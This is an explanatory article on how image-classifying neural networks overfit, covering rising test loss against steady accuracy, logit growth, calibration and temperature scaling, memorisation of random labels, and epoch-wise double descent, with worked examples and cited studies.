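# How neural networks overfit during training, and what early stopping, dropout, batch normalisation and soft targets change

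## What does it mean for a network to overfit, and how is it measured?

Overfitting happens when a statistical model fits its training data in ways that make its predictions on new data worse. The problem long predates neural networks. A polynomial with as many coefficients as a graph has points can run through every point, including those displaced by measurement error, and will often miss the next point badly. Neural networks have far more adjustable numbers (their weights) than such a curve. An image classifier, a network that assigns each picture to one of a fixed set of classes, can usually fit its training labels almost perfectly if trained for long enough.

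Low training error does not imply low error on new pictures, but according to *Generalization*, part of the online textbook *Dive into Deep Learning*, it does not imply high error either. Evidence of overfitting has to come from pictures that were not used in training, and it depends on the measure. One can count how many pictures the network gets right or assess how good its stated probabilities are. These two measures often give different results, so a claim of overfitting means little unless the measure is specified.

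### From pixels to a probability

In *Experimental Analysis of Neural Network-Based Image Classification on the CIFAR-10 Dataset*, Erkek, Balci and Halay (2026) trained a small network on colour photographs 32 pixels on a side. A photograph of a cat, for example, enters the network as 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 numbers, one per pixel for each of red, green and blue, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. Six convolutional layers slide small grids of weights across the picture, so the same weights can detect an edge or a patch of fur wherever it appears. Along the way, three max-pooling layers shrink the result by keeping only the largest value in every 2 × 2 block.

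The last internal layer, the penultimate layer, holds a list of numbers that summarises the photograph. The final layer takes a weighted sum of that list for each class, which gives ten raw scores, the logits. A logit can be any number, positive or negative. The softmax function converts the logits $s_k$ into probabilities that add up to 1:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{s_k}}{\sum_j e^{s_j}}$$

With only three classes, and logits of 2 for cat, 1 for dog and −1 for ship, the probabilities are 0.705, 0.260 and 0.035.

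The photograph comes with a hard label: a target $y$ that gives probability 1 to cat and 0 to everything else (the literature also says "one-hot"). The cross-entropy loss compares target and prediction:

$$\ell = -\sum_k y_k \log p_k$$

A hard label has only one nonzero entry, so the sum reduces to $-\log p$ for the correct class, here $-\log 0.705 = 0.35$. The loss is zero when the network assigns the cat probability 1, and it grows without limit as that probability approaches 0.

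Now the weights change. The derivative of the loss with respect to each logit is simply $p_k - y_k$, which in the example gives −0.295 for cat, 0.260 for dog and 0.035 for ship. The loss falls if the cat logit rises or the other two drop, and the dog logit matters far more than the ship logit. Backpropagation, which is the chain rule worked backwards through the layers, turns these numbers into a gradient for every weight. The optimiser then takes a small step against the gradient,

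$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \eta\, g_t,$$

where $\theta$ stands for all the weights, $g$ for the gradient and $\eta$ for the learning rate. In practice $g$ is an average over a mini-batch of pictures. Erkek and colleagues used batches of 128, a learning rate of 0.001 and Adam, an optimiser that adapts the step for each weight using running averages of past gradients and their squares. They had 45,000 training photographs, so an epoch, one full pass through the training set, came to 352 steps.

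### Test loss and test accuracy

Training adjusts the weights using gradients computed on the training set. Engineers leave a validation set out of this computation and use it to choose settings, such as the number of epochs or the size of the network. They should use a test set only at the end, because every choice based on it biases the final estimate. Dive into Deep Learning asks, "But if we overfit the test data, how would we ever know?"

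Researchers don't always follow this procedure. The textbook's experiments have no true test set, and *Forget Me Not* (Stern, Corn and Weinshall, 2025) uses "test set" and "validation set" interchangeably. *Soft Target Regularization* (Aghajanyan, 2016) reports the lowest loss and highest accuracy that each network reached at any time during training, both measured on the test images of MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits. Those figures therefore come from the moment when the network did best on the test set, which nobody could have identified without looking at the test results.

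Test loss is the average cross-entropy on images outside the training set. Test accuracy is the share of those images for which the correct class has the highest score. Suppose someone saves a network's weights at two points in training (each saved copy is a checkpoint) and shows both copies the same three new photographs:

| Photograph | Probability of correct class, early | Loss | Probability of correct class, late | Loss |
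|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 0.60 | 0.51 | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| Ship | 0.70 | 0.36 | 0.98 | 0.02 |
| Dog (top score: cat) | 0.40 | 0.92 | 0.02 | 3.91 |
| Average loss | | 0.59 | | 1.33 |

Accuracy is two out of three at both checkpoints, so someone who watched only accuracy would report no change. But the loss more than doubles, and the dog accounts for nearly all of it. Looking at loss alone would suggest serious overfitting.

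### The datasets

Five public datasets recur in experiments on overfitting.

- MNIST has 60,000 training and 10,000 test images of handwritten digits, in grey and 28 pixels square; LeCun, Cortes and Burges, in *The MNIST Database*, made sure that no writer contributed to both sets.
- SVHN consists of digits cropped from Street View photographs of house numbers, and Hugging Face's *Dataset Card for Street View House Numbers* lists 73,257 for training, 26,032 for testing and another 531,131 as extras.
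- CIFAR-10, which Krizhevsky, in *The CIFAR-10 dataset*, describes, has 50,000 training and 10,000 test photographs, 32 pixels square, in ten classes: airplane, automobile, bird, cat, deer, dog, frog, horse, ship and truck.
- CIFAR-100 has the same size and format but 100 classes, with only 500 training images each, and Krizhevsky and colleagues grouped the classes into 20 superclasses such as "large carnivores".
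- ImageNet, in the version most researchers use, covers 1,000 classes; the ImageNet site gives 1,281,167 training, 50,000 validation and 100,000 test images, with between 732 and 1,300 training images per class.

### One training run on CIFAR-10

Erkek and colleagues trained their network for ten epochs without strong regularisation or data augmentation (adding shifted, flipped or otherwise altered copies of the training images). They held back 5,000 of the training photographs for validation and published the whole training log.

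| Epoch | Training loss | Validation loss | Validation accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.806 | 1.500 | 44.0% |
| 1 | 1.276 | 1.180 | 56.9% |
| 2 | 0.990 | 0.939 | 66.9% |
| 3 | 0.806 | 0.849 | 70.8% |
| 4 | 0.663 | 0.772 | 73.7% |
| 5 | 0.532 | 0.814 | 73.4% |
| 6 | 0.405 | 0.773 | 74.8% |
| 7 | 0.299 | 0.866 | 74.5% |
| 8 | 0.225 | 0.949 | 74.3% |
| 9 | 0.160 | 1.126 | 73.6% |

A network that spread its probability evenly over the ten classes would have a loss of $\log 10$, about 2.30. Both losses start below that and fall together. Validation loss is lower than training loss for three epochs, probably because training software commonly averages the training loss over the whole epoch, while the weights are still improving, and computes the validation loss at the end.

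The training and validation loss curves cross at epoch 3. Validation loss reaches its minimum of 0.772 at epoch 4, returns almost to that value at epoch 6, and then climbs to 1.126 by epoch 9, 46% above the minimum. Training loss falls throughout. These losses can be converted into a typical probability for the correct class (a geometric mean). On validation photographs, this probability drops from 0.46 at epoch 4 to 0.32 at epoch 9, while on training photographs it ends at 0.85.

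Accuracy gives a much weaker signal, peaking at 74.8% and ending at 73.6%. Between epochs 4 and 9, the share of photographs classified correctly barely changes (73.67% and 73.60%), but the loss rises by almost half from its minimum. Erkek and colleagues attribute the network's much poorer probabilities mainly to overconfidence in its wrong answers.

This network clearly overfits after epoch 6 when judged by loss, but may overfit only slightly when judged by accuracy. The 1.2-point fall in accuracy is weak evidence because it comes from one run on one split of the data, and an accuracy near 75% on 5,000 images has a standard error of about 0.6 percentage points. Erkek and colleagues themselves recommend repeating the run with several random seeds. Other networks have also done much better than 75% on this dataset. An early convolutional network that Krizhevsky lists as a baseline had 18% test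 error without augmentation. *The Role of Noisy Data in Improving CNN Robustness for Image Classification* (2026) contains curves, averaged over ten runs of 200 epochs, in which validation accuracy settles at about 93% and training accuracy is above 99%.

The same pattern is more severe when the training set is smaller. In a demonstration from the textbook *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026), a network learns to tell plus signs from circles using only 12 noisy images. It classifies all 12 correctly, but only 72.7% of 150 validation images. Validation loss reaches its minimum of 0.456 at epoch 277, then rises to 0.573 by epoch 400. The final loss is still below 0.693, the loss from giving each class a 50% probability, so the overfitted network has learned something about plus signs and circles that applies beyond its training images.

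### Gaps, declines and forgotten images

Researchers define overfitting in different ways. In Dive into Deep Learning's *Generalization in Deep Learning*, a model overfits when it fits the training data much better than the test data. Pavlitskaya, Oswald and Zöllner (2022), in *Measuring Overfitting in Convolutional Neural Networks using Adversarial Perturbations and Label Noise*, found no uniform measure of overfitting in the literature and used a common one, training accuracy minus validation accuracy. Among eight CIFAR-10 networks of the VGG type (a plain stack of convolutional layers), this gap ranged from 7 percentage points, for a regularised network trained on 45,000 images, to 54 points, for a large unregularised one trained on 5,000.

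The gap is easy to compute but can rank networks in the wrong order. Pavlitskaya and colleagues also trained ResNets, which have shortcut connections that skip layers. One small unregularised ResNet had a gap of 8.3 points and a validation accuracy of 82.8%. A larger, regularised one had a gap of 12.1 points and a validation accuracy of 87.9%. Judged by the gap, the larger network overfits more, yet it is five points more accurate on new photographs. A gap shows that a network does better on the images it was trained on, but fitting those images has not necessarily made it worse on new ones.

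A decline over time comes closer to showing such a cost. In the textbook definition that Stern and colleagues start from, a network overfits if its test accuracy at some earlier epoch was at least as high as at the end, while training accuracy kept rising. They argue that this misses a good deal, since a network can lose some images and gain others in the same period. Their forget fraction $F_e$ is the share of test images that the network classified correctly at epoch $e$ and gets wrong at the end. With $L_e$ for the share that went the other way,

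$$\text{final accuracy} = \text{accuracy at epoch } e + L_e - F_e.$$

Accuracy falls only when $F_e$ exceeds $L_e$. In the CIFAR-10 run above, the network must have classified at least 1.2% of validation photographs correctly at epoch 6 but wrongly at epoch 9. The true share could be much larger, because each newly correct photograph offsets a forgotten one in the accuracy. Stern and colleagues found such forgetting on standard datasets even where test accuracy kept improving. On ImageNet, larger networks forgot more, although their accuracy was about the same as that of smaller ones.

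Test loss can also get worse while accuracy improves. In *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017) found that the test error of a 110-layer ResNet on CIFAR-100 fell from 29% to 27% during a stretch of training in which its test loss rose.

Aghajanyan proposed another sign of overfitting, based on the scores a network gives to the wrong classes. A network that recognises a German Shepherd should still give its next-highest score to a similar dog, such as a Belgian Shepherd. Aghajanyan hypothesises that overfitting starts when most of these class similarities begin to disappear from the network's predictions. Neither the loss under hard labels nor the accuracy tests this directly, because the loss depends only on the probability of the correct class and the accuracy only on which class scores highest.

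### Regularisers

Goodfellow and colleagues (2016), quoted in Jeong and Han's lecture slides *Regularization*, define a regulariser as any change to a learning algorithm meant to reduce its error on new data but not its training error. This definition covers changes to the length of training, the network and the labels.

Early stopping ends training once the validation error has gone a set number of epochs without improving by some small amount. Dropout (Srivastava, Hinton and colleagues, 2014) switches off randomly chosen units during training, then uses the full network with smaller weights for prediction. Batch normalisation shifts and rescales each unit's values using their mean and variance within the current mini-batch. Ioffe and Szegedy (2015) introduced it mainly to speed up training. Soft targets replace the hard label with one that spreads some probability over several classes.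 In Aghajanyan's SoftTarget regularisation, the extra probability comes from a running average of the network's own past predictions.

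## Why can test loss rise while accuracy holds steady?

In the CIFAR-10 run by Erkek and colleagues, validation loss rose by almost half after epoch 6, while accuracy fell only slightly. Growth in the network's logits can produce this pattern on its own.

### Larger logits

Multiplying all of a network's logits by 1.25 keeps every image's predicted class the same, but it widens the differences between the logits, so the softmax function produces more extreme probabilities. Salman and Liu (2019), in *Overfitting Mechanism and Avoidance in Deep Neural Networks*, give an example with four classes and logits of 0, 0.5, 1 and 2. The multiplication raises the top class's probability from 0.579 to 0.657. If that class is correct, the loss falls from 0.546 to 0.420. If the correct class is the one with logit 0, the loss rises from 2.546 to 2.920.

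More generally, let $\alpha$ be the factor that multiplies the logits $s_k$, and let $y$ be the correct class. The loss on one image then changes with $\alpha$ at the rate

$$\frac{d\ell}{d\alpha} = \sum_k p_k s_k - s_y.$$

The sum is an average of the logits, weighted by the network's probabilities. Scaling up the logits lowers the loss whenever the correct logit is above this average. This is always true for a correctly classified image, because its correct logit is the highest. The loss on a misclassified image may also fall at first if its correct logit is second-highest and close to the top. But the average moves towards the highest logit as $\alpha$ grows, so the loss on every misclassified image eventually rises.

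Late in training, a large network classifies nearly all its training images correctly. It can then lower the loss on those images by increasing the weights of its final layer, which makes the logits larger. This growth has no natural end, because cross-entropy with hard labels reaches zero only in the limit of infinite logits. The test set still contains misclassified images, and each one adds more to the test loss as the logits grow.

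### A worked example

Suppose a network classifies 100 test images from two classes. The margin for each image is the correct logit minus the other logit, and the loss is $\log(1 + e^{-\text{margin}})$. The network gets 90 images right, each with margin $m$, and 10 wrong, each with margin $-m/2$. Training then scales up all the logits, and $m$ rises from 1 to 8.

| $m$ | Probability of correct class, 90 right images | Probability of correct class, 10 wrong images | Mean loss | Share of loss from wrong images |
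|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.731 | 0.378 | 0.379 | 26% |
| 2 | 0.881 | 0.269 | 0.246 | 53% |
| 4 | 0.982 | 0.119 | 0.229 | 93% |
| 8 | 0.9997 | 0.018 | 0.402 | 99.9% |

Accuracy is 90% in every row. The mean loss falls at first because the loss falls on nine images for every one on which it rises. But the loss on the correctly classified images shrinks exponentially and is soon too close to zero to fall much further, while the loss on each misclassified image grows by about half a unit for every unit of $m$. The mean is lowest, at 0.214, when $m$ is about 3.04. With fewer misclassified images, the mean would start rising at a larger $m$, but even one would eventually make it rise.

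### Splitting the loss by correctness

Salman and Liu looked for this pattern in a network trained on 7,291 handwritten digits from US postal codes. They measured validation loss on 2,007 other digits, separately for correctly classified and misclassified images. The loss fell for the correctly classified images and rose for the misclassified ones. In a related experiment with only 1,000 MNIST training images, validation loss rose while validation accuracy stayed almost constant.

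One weakness of this evidence is that images move between the two groups during training. If a network corrects its mildest errors, the average loss on the remaining errors goes up even if no image's loss has risen. Steady accuracy doesn't rule this out, since images can move in both directions, as Stern and colleagues showed in their work on forgetting.

Mukhoti, Kulharia and colleagues (2020), in *Calibrating Deep Neural Networks using Focal Loss*, found the same pattern in a 50-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10. Test loss rose markedly after epoch 150, when they cut the learning rate to a tenth of its previous value, and the whole increase came from misclassified images. The network also concentrated more of its predicted probability on one class, whether the prediction was right or wrong.

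They then changed the loss function, which is a better test of the explanation. Focal loss multiplies the cross-entropy by $(1-p)^\gamma$, where $p$ is the probability of the correct class and $\gamma$ is a positive number, so an image contributes very little once $p$ is close to 1. Training therefore does much less to keep increasing the logits. The final layer's weights were at first larger under focal loss than under cross-entropy, but became smaller between epochs 150 and 250, around the time the cross-entropy network's test loss was climbing. The test loss of the focal-loss networks stayed low. Focal loss also gives difficult images relatively more influence, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of logit size, but the results fit the explanation well.

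### How fast do the logits grow?

Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, answered this for a much simpler model: a linear classifier, trained by gradient descent on data that a flat boundary can separate perfectly. After $t$ steps its weights are

$$w(t) = \hat{w} \log t + \rho(t),$$

where $\hat{w}$ points in the direction that leaves the widest gap between the boundary and the nearest training points, and the remainder $\rho(t)$ stays bounded for almost all datasets.

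The margin on a training point grows logarithmically because the gradient shrinks as the margin grows. Once the margin $r$ is large, the point's loss and gradient are both close to $e^{-r}$. Ignoring constants, the margin grows at the rate $dr/dt = e^{-r}$, which gives $r = \log t$. Each extra unit of margin requires about 2.7 times as much total training time, and the training loss falls in proportion to $1/t$. The loss on a validation point on the wrong side of the final boundary grows in proportion to $\log t$, so one such point makes the validation loss increase without limit.

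Meanwhile, the direction of the weights keeps improving, even more slowly than the training loss falls, so test accuracy can improve long after the training error reaches zero. Soudry and colleagues illustrated this with a convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10 for 4,000 epochs without regularisation.

| Epoch | Size of final-layer weights | Training loss | Training error | Validation loss | Validation error |
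|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 13.6 | 0.1 | 4% | 0.52 | 12.4% |
| 100 | 16.5 | 0.03 | 1.2% | 0.55 | 10.4% |
| 200 | 19.6 | 0.02 | 0.6% | 0.77 | 11.1% |
| 400 | 20.3 | 0.002 | 0.07% | 0.77 | 9.1% |
| 2,000 | 25.9 | 0.0001 | 0% | 1.01 | 8.92% |
| 4,000 | 27.5 | 0.00003 | 0% | 1.18 | 8.9% |

Validation loss more than doubles, yet the network makes over a quarter fewer errors at the end than at epoch 50. The last two rows come closest to the worked example. Between those rows, the error rate stays practically the same, while the weights grow by 6% and the loss rises by 17%.

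The theorem extends to deep networks only in special cases, such as training a single layer while the others stay fixed. Adam, the optimiser that Erkek and colleagues used, can also lead to a different boundary. But with any optimiser, a linear classifier's weights must grow without limit for its loss to approach zero on separable data.

A rising validation loss can mean that the model is getting worse, though Soudry and colleagues concluded that it does not show this and advised watching the validation error instead. Wu, Bartlett and colleagues (2025), in *Benefits of Early Stopping in Gradient Descent for Overparameterized Logistic Regression*, studied linear classifiers with more weights than training examples, on data whose labels are partly random. If training runs to convergence, the expected loss on new data is infinite, and the predicted probabilities stay wrong by a constant amount.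 With a well-chosen stopping time, the predicted probabilities approach the true ones as the training set grows. In a simulation with 2,000 weights and 1,000 examples, the classification error also rose once the classifier had fitted all the training labels. Whether accuracy holds steady therefore seems to depend on how good the decision boundary is that training is approaching. When fitting the last few labels means fitting noise, accuracy can fall as the loss rises.

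### Temperature scaling

Guo and colleagues brought the problem to wide attention in 2017 with a ResNet trained on CIFAR-100, whose test loss rose while its error kept falling. They wrote that overfitting in such networks "manifests in probabilistic error rather than classification error".

If oversized logits are to blame, making them smaller should repair much of the damage. Temperature scaling does this after training by dividing every logit by the same number $T$, the temperature:

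$$q_k = \frac{e^{s_k/T}}{\sum_j e^{s_j/T}}$$

A temperature $T$ above 1 makes the probabilities less extreme. Engineers keep the network's weights fixed and choose the $T$ that gives the lowest loss on a validation set. The order of the logits doesn't change, so accuracy stays the same. In the worked example, a temperature of about 2.6 would reduce $m$ from 8 back to 3.04 and the loss from 0.402 to 0.214.

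Guo and colleagues also measured calibration, the agreement between stated probabilities and actual frequencies. Of all the images to which a well-calibrated network gives a top probability of 0.8, it classifies 80% correctly. Their measure, the expected calibration error (ECE), sorts predictions into bins $B_m$ by their top probability, the confidence, and averages the gap between accuracy and mean confidence over all $n$ images:

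$$\text{ECE} = \sum_m \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

| Network and dataset | Test error | Test loss before scaling | Test loss after | ECE before | ECE after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-110, CIFAR-10 | 6.21% | 0.329 | 0.210 | 4.60% | 0.83% |
| ResNet-110, CIFAR-100 | 27.83% | 1.498 | 1.044 | 16.53% | 1.26% |
| LeNet-5, CIFAR-100 | 44.92% | 1.664 | 1.656 | 4.85% | 2.02% |
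| ResNet-152, ImageNet | 22.31% | 0.896 | 0.866 | 5.48% | 1.86% |

On CIFAR-100, scaling the logits by a single number cut the large ResNet's test loss by 30% but barely changed the loss of LeNet-5, a small network of a 1990s design. Before scaling, LeNet's loss was only 11% higher than the ResNet's, although it misclassified 17 more images in every hundred. After scaling, LeNet's loss was 59% higher, so the raw losses had hidden most of the ResNet's advantage.

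Other results from the same experiments suggest that the overall size of the logits is the main problem. The best temperature rose throughout training. When Guo and colleagues allowed a separate factor for each class, the factors were nearly equal. Increasing weight decay, a penalty on large weights, kept improving calibration well beyond the amount that gave the best accuracy. Guo and colleagues were careful not to claim that any one of the design choices they examined causes miscalibration.

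### Calibration error and refinement error

The loss that temperature scaling removes is different in kind from the loss that remains. Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Early Stopping*, used this to follow two parts of the loss through training. Let $f(X)$ be the probabilities a network gives for an image $X$, and let $C$ be the actual class frequencies among all images that receive those same probabilities. The expected cross-entropy is then exactly

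$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_k C_k \log \frac{C_k}{f_k(X)}\right] + \mathbb{E}\left[-\sum_k C_k \log C_k\right].$$

The left-hand term is the calibration error, which is zero when the predicted probabilities match the frequencies. The ECE measures the same kind of mismatch, but in percentage points of confidence rather than units of loss. The right-hand term is the refinement error, which depends on how well the network's outputs distinguish the classes, regardless of the probabilities attached to those outputs.

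Suppose a network gives "cat" a probability of 0.9 for each of 100 images, of which 70 show cats and 30 show dogs. The average loss is 0.765. Replacing 0.9 with 0.7 lowers it to 0.611, the lowest possible when every image gets the same probability. The calibration error is the difference, 0.154, and the refinement error is the remaining 0.611. To reduce the refinement error, the network would have to distinguish some of the cats from the dogs.

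Berta and colleagues proved that the refinement error equals the lowest loss that any correction of the network's output probabilities can achieve. This minimum can't be computed directly from a limited number of images, because a flexible enough correction would fit chance patterns in the sample. In the worked example, the network misclassifies every image with a margin half the usual size, so a correction could swap the two classes for those images and bring the loss to zero.

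Their practical estimate uses only temperature scaling to correct calibration. After each epoch, they find the temperature that minimises validation loss. The loss after scaling estimates refinement error, and the reduction in loss estimates calibration error. The split is approximate because any miscalibration that a single temperature cannot correct is counted as refinement error. It is exact in an idealised case with a linear classifier and two equally common classes whose features follow mirror-image Gaussian distributions. In that case, refinement error depends only on the direction of the weights, and rescaling them to the right length removes all calibration error.

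Berta and colleagues plotted estimates of calibration error and refinement error for an 18-layer ResNet trained on CIFAR-10. Calibration error reached its minimum first and then rose while refinement error was still falling. The validation loss, which is their sum, was lowest at an epoch between the two minima, so stopping at the lowest refinement error would mean training for longer. For a stretch after that epoch, the loss rose even though the network was still getting better at separating the classes. The effect is probably smaller in most training runs, because they left out weight decay in this one to make the growth in calibration error easier to see.

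Calibration error doesn't always start rising before refinement error. In a theoretical analysis of logistic regression, it rose first in almost all cases where most input features were about equally informative. When a few informative features were mixed with many poor ones, refinement error tended to reach its minimum earlier. A rise in loss can then mean that the classifier is getting worse at telling the classes apart.

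### Where miscalibration remains common

The mechanism depends on repetition because a network that sees the same images in every epoch can get nearly all of them right, leaving few training errors to limit the size of the logits. In a single pass over a very large dataset, each example is new when the network computes its gradient, so confident mistakes keep shrinking the logits. Berta and colleagues therefore describe miscalibration as widespread in training over many epochs, including most fine-tuning (further training of an existing model for a particular task), and as less common after single-pass pretraining.

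Recent work on image classifiers and language models supports this. Xie, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Not Train Away Uncertainty*, found that models were better calibrated early in training or fine-tuning, and that the later stages added little accuracy but considerable calibration error. *Diffusion Language Models are Super Data Learners* (2025) reports a similar pattern in language models trained repeatedly on the same text. The models' validation loss rose while their accuracy on multiple-choice tests kept improving, because the gap between the loss on the right answer and the loss on the alternatives continued to widen.

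How much fine-tuning harms calibration depends on the method. *M-PFT* (2026) reports results for CLIP, a model pretrained to match images with captions. On classes left out of the tuning, CLIP's expected calibration error was 4.43% without tuning, 12.63% after tuning with a method called CoOp, and 9.03% after tuning with another, ProDA. However, *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?* (2025) found that on images unlike the training data, classifiers fine-tuned from large pretrained models were substantially better calibrated than classifiers trained from scratch.

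Some pretrained image models are underconfident instead. In *Beyond Overconfidence*, Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner (2025) tested three recent designs, ConvNeXt, EVA and BEiT, and found that their stated probabilities on ImageNet were too low. ConvNeXt classified 86.2% of images correctly but had an ECE of 9.4%, against 3.8% for an older Vision Transformer with 81.8% accuracy. The newer models combine extensive pretraining with strong regularisation, and the comparison doesn't show which of the two is responsible. Temperature scaling can also correct underconfidence, using a temperature below 1, and it cut ConvNeXt's ECE to 1.6%.

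However, a temperature chosen on ordinary images can worsen calibration on very different ones. On heavily corrupted ImageNet images, temperature scaling raised EVA's ECE by 1.8 percentage points at the second-highest level of corruption and by 3.4 at the highest. Corruption lowers accuracy more than confidence, and EVA's original underconfidence had partly offset this.

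## What does a network learn first, and when does it memorise?

Growing logits can raise the test loss without changing any predicted class. Over a training run, though, many predicted classes do change, and whether the changes help depends largely on what the network is fitting at the time. Early on it mostly fits patterns that many images share, and later it also fits labels that no shared pattern predicts. It has to memorise these labels, meaning it gets them right only because those particular images were in the training set.

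### Training on random labels

Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, replaced the labels of the CIFAR-10 training images with random ones and trained several networks on them. Nothing in a picture predicts a random label, so any training accuracy beyond the 10% expected from guessing must come from memorisation. Two of the networks were small versions of the convolutional networks Inception and AlexNet. The third had a single hidden layer of 512 units, each connected to every pixel. None of the runs below used weight decay or data augmentation.

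| Network | Training accuracy, random labels | Test accuracy, random labels | Training accuracy, true labels | Test accuracy, true labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception | 100% | 9.8% | 100% | 85.8% |
| Small AlexNet | 99.8% | 9.9% | 100% | 76.1% |
| One hidden layer | 99.3% | 10.6% | 100% | 50.5% |

All three networks fitted the random labels almost as completely as the true ones. Zhang and colleagues didn't have to change the learning-rate schedule, and training took only a small constant factor longer. A version of Inception without batch normalisation fitted the random labels just as well. On ImageNet, a larger Inception network fitted 95.2% of about 1.28 million random labels from 1,000 classes, and 91.2% with dropout and weight decay.

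The networks have more than enough weights to memorise their training labels. Zhang and colleagues proved that a network with one hidden layer and $2n + d$ weights can reproduce any labelling of $n$ examples with $d$ inputs each. They cropped the CIFAR-10 images to 28 × 28 pixels, with three colour values per pixel, so $d$ is 2,352 and 102,352 weights are enough for all 50,000 images. Their small Inception network had about 16 times as many. The proof doesn't guarantee that training will find suitable weights, but ordinary training did so in their experiments.

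*Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) argues that the functions a network can represent are not limited to simple ones, even counting only those that training can find, because a network limited to fairly simple functions would have failed to fit the random labels. Many researchers had assumed that networks do well on new images because their design, or the regularisers used in training, imposes such a limit. What a network learns must therefore depend heavily on the data. When Zhang and colleagues randomised only some of the labels, the networks still fitted every training label, but they also learned the remaining regularity, so their test error rose steadily with the share of random labels instead of jumping to 90%.

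The experiment shows that networks can memorise a whole dataset, but not that they do so when the labels are true. Even with random labels, networks also learn about the images themselves. In *What Do Neural Networks Learn When Trained With Random Labels?* (2020), VGG-type networks trained first on randomly labelled CIFAR-10 images and then on fresh images from the same dataset. The random-label training helped in some settings and hurt in others. The paper attributes the benefit to alignment between the network's weights and the directions in which the images vary most.

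### Shared patterns come first

Early in training, a network learns some real images much more easily than others, which would not be expected if it memorised them one by one. In *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks*, Arpit, Jastrzębski and colleagues (2017) trained a network for a single epoch from 100 random starts and recorded how often it misclassified each of 1,000 examples. With real data, it got many examples right in nearly every run and many others wrong in nearly every run. When they replaced the images with random noise, the error rates varied between examples about as much as they would by chance. With real images and random labels, the error rates varied more than they would by chance, which agrees with the finding that networks pick up some structure even when the labels are random.

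Arpit and colleagues also measured how long networks took to reach 100% training accuracy. Adding examples increased this time much more when some of the images were noise. The network has to memorise each noise image separately, whereas another ordinary picture of a ship mostly repeats what it has already learned about ships.

To find out which kind of learning comes first, Arpit and colleagues gave between 20% and 80% of the MNIST and CIFAR-10 training images random labels. Validation accuracy peaked before the network reached high training accuracy, then fell as the network fitted the random labels. Stopping at the peak would have left most of those labels unlearned. The boundaries between predicted classes also became more intricate as the network moved from fitting real patterns to fitting noise. The researchers estimated this by altering the pixel values of validation images by at most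 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 255. The share of images whose predicted class changed as a result increased greatly during training. Among the regularisers they tried, dropout was the most effective at slowing memorisation.

The evidence for this order is clearest when experimenters have corrupted some of the labels, because they then know which labels a network can only memorise. Nobody knows this for an ordinary dataset, but its images differ in a similar way. In *An Empirical Study of Example Forgetting during Deep Neural Network Learning*, Toneva, Sordoni and colleagues (2018) counted how often a network classified a training image correctly and later misclassified it. This happened often for some images and never for others, and the images that were never forgotten were largely the same for networks of different designs. Toneva and colleagues could leave out a significant fraction of the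 training set, chosen by these counts, and still match the best test accuracy. The network could apparently learn most of what those images had to offer from the rest of the set.

### When test error falls twice

Arpit's networks became less accurate as they fitted wrong labels, but accuracy can recover with much longer training. In *Deep Double Descent*, Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues (2019) changed 20% of the CIFAR-10 training labels to a randomly chosen wrong class and trained 18-layer ResNets of different widths for up to 4,000 epochs. In narrow networks, test error fell throughout training. In medium-width networks, which could only just fit all the labels by the end, it fell and then rose. In wide networks, it fell, rose and fell again, a pattern called epoch-wise double descent. With 10% wrong labels, test error at the end of training could be lower than at the first minimum.

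Nakkiran and colleagues explain this with what they call effective model complexity, the largest number of training examples that a given network and training procedure can fit almost perfectly:

$$\text{EMC} = \max\{\,n : \text{average training error on } n \text{ examples} \le \varepsilon\,\}$$

Longer training raises the EMC, and so does a wider network. Nakkiran and colleagues hypothesise that extra complexity reduces test error when the EMC is well below or well above the number of training images, and may increase it when the two are about equal. A network that can barely fit all its labels has, in effect, only one way to do so, and fitting the wrong labels distorts its predictions everywhere. A more complex network can fit the same labels in many ways, and training tends to find one in which the wrong labels do little damage elsewhere. They present this explanation as an intuition,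 which theory supports only for linear models. They set $\varepsilon$ to 0.1 as a rule of thumb and couldn't predict how wide the range would be in which extra complexity may increase test error.

In *Deep Exploration of Epoch-wise Double Descent in Noisy Data*, Kubo, Uda and Iida (2026) trained a seven-layer fully connected network on CIFAR-10 with 30% of the labels wrong, and tracked correctly and wrongly labelled training images separately. For about the first 100 epochs, the network fitted only the correct labels. Between epochs 100 and 7,000 it also fitted the wrong ones, and test loss rose. After that, test loss fell again, although the network still fitted the wrong labels closely.

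They then looked for the point at which the network begins to treat a mislabelled frog differently from a correctly labelled one. For each class, they averaged a layer's activations separately over the correctly labelled and the mislabelled images, then compared the two averages. The distance between the averages grew during training, most of all in the layers near the output, while the activations for correctly classified test images stayed close to those for correctly labelled training images. The network could therefore give mislabelled frogs their wrong labels without much effect on how it classified new frogs. But this separation can't be the whole explanation, because a five-layer network separated the two groups about as well and fitted the labels to a similar degree, yet its test loss never had a second descent.

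Epoch-wise double descent also seems to need a fair number of wrong labels. *When and how epochwise double descent happens* (2021) reports experiments on CIFAR-10 with ten random seeds for every combination of network width and noise level. No network showed the effect with less than 2.5% wrong labels, but it was strong in the wider networks with 10%. *Two Speeds of Learning* (2026) describes an experiment in which the effect vanished when the wrong labels were removed. There, a separate linear classifier applied to the network's internal features was more accurate than the network, so some of the network's error came from how it used those features. Nakkiran and colleagues found a peak in test error on CIFAR-100 without added label noise, but it appeared as they varied the size of the network, not the length of training.

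*Early Stopping in Deep Networks* gives a rival account of the second descent, in which different parts of a network learn at different speeds and each part has its own fall and rise in error. The sum of these curves can have two minima. Adjusting the step sizes of these parts removed the double descent and improved the result at the best stopping point. On this account, the outcome depends on which parts of the network have had time to learn, so the number of epochs is not simply a measure of complexity.

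### The path of a single image

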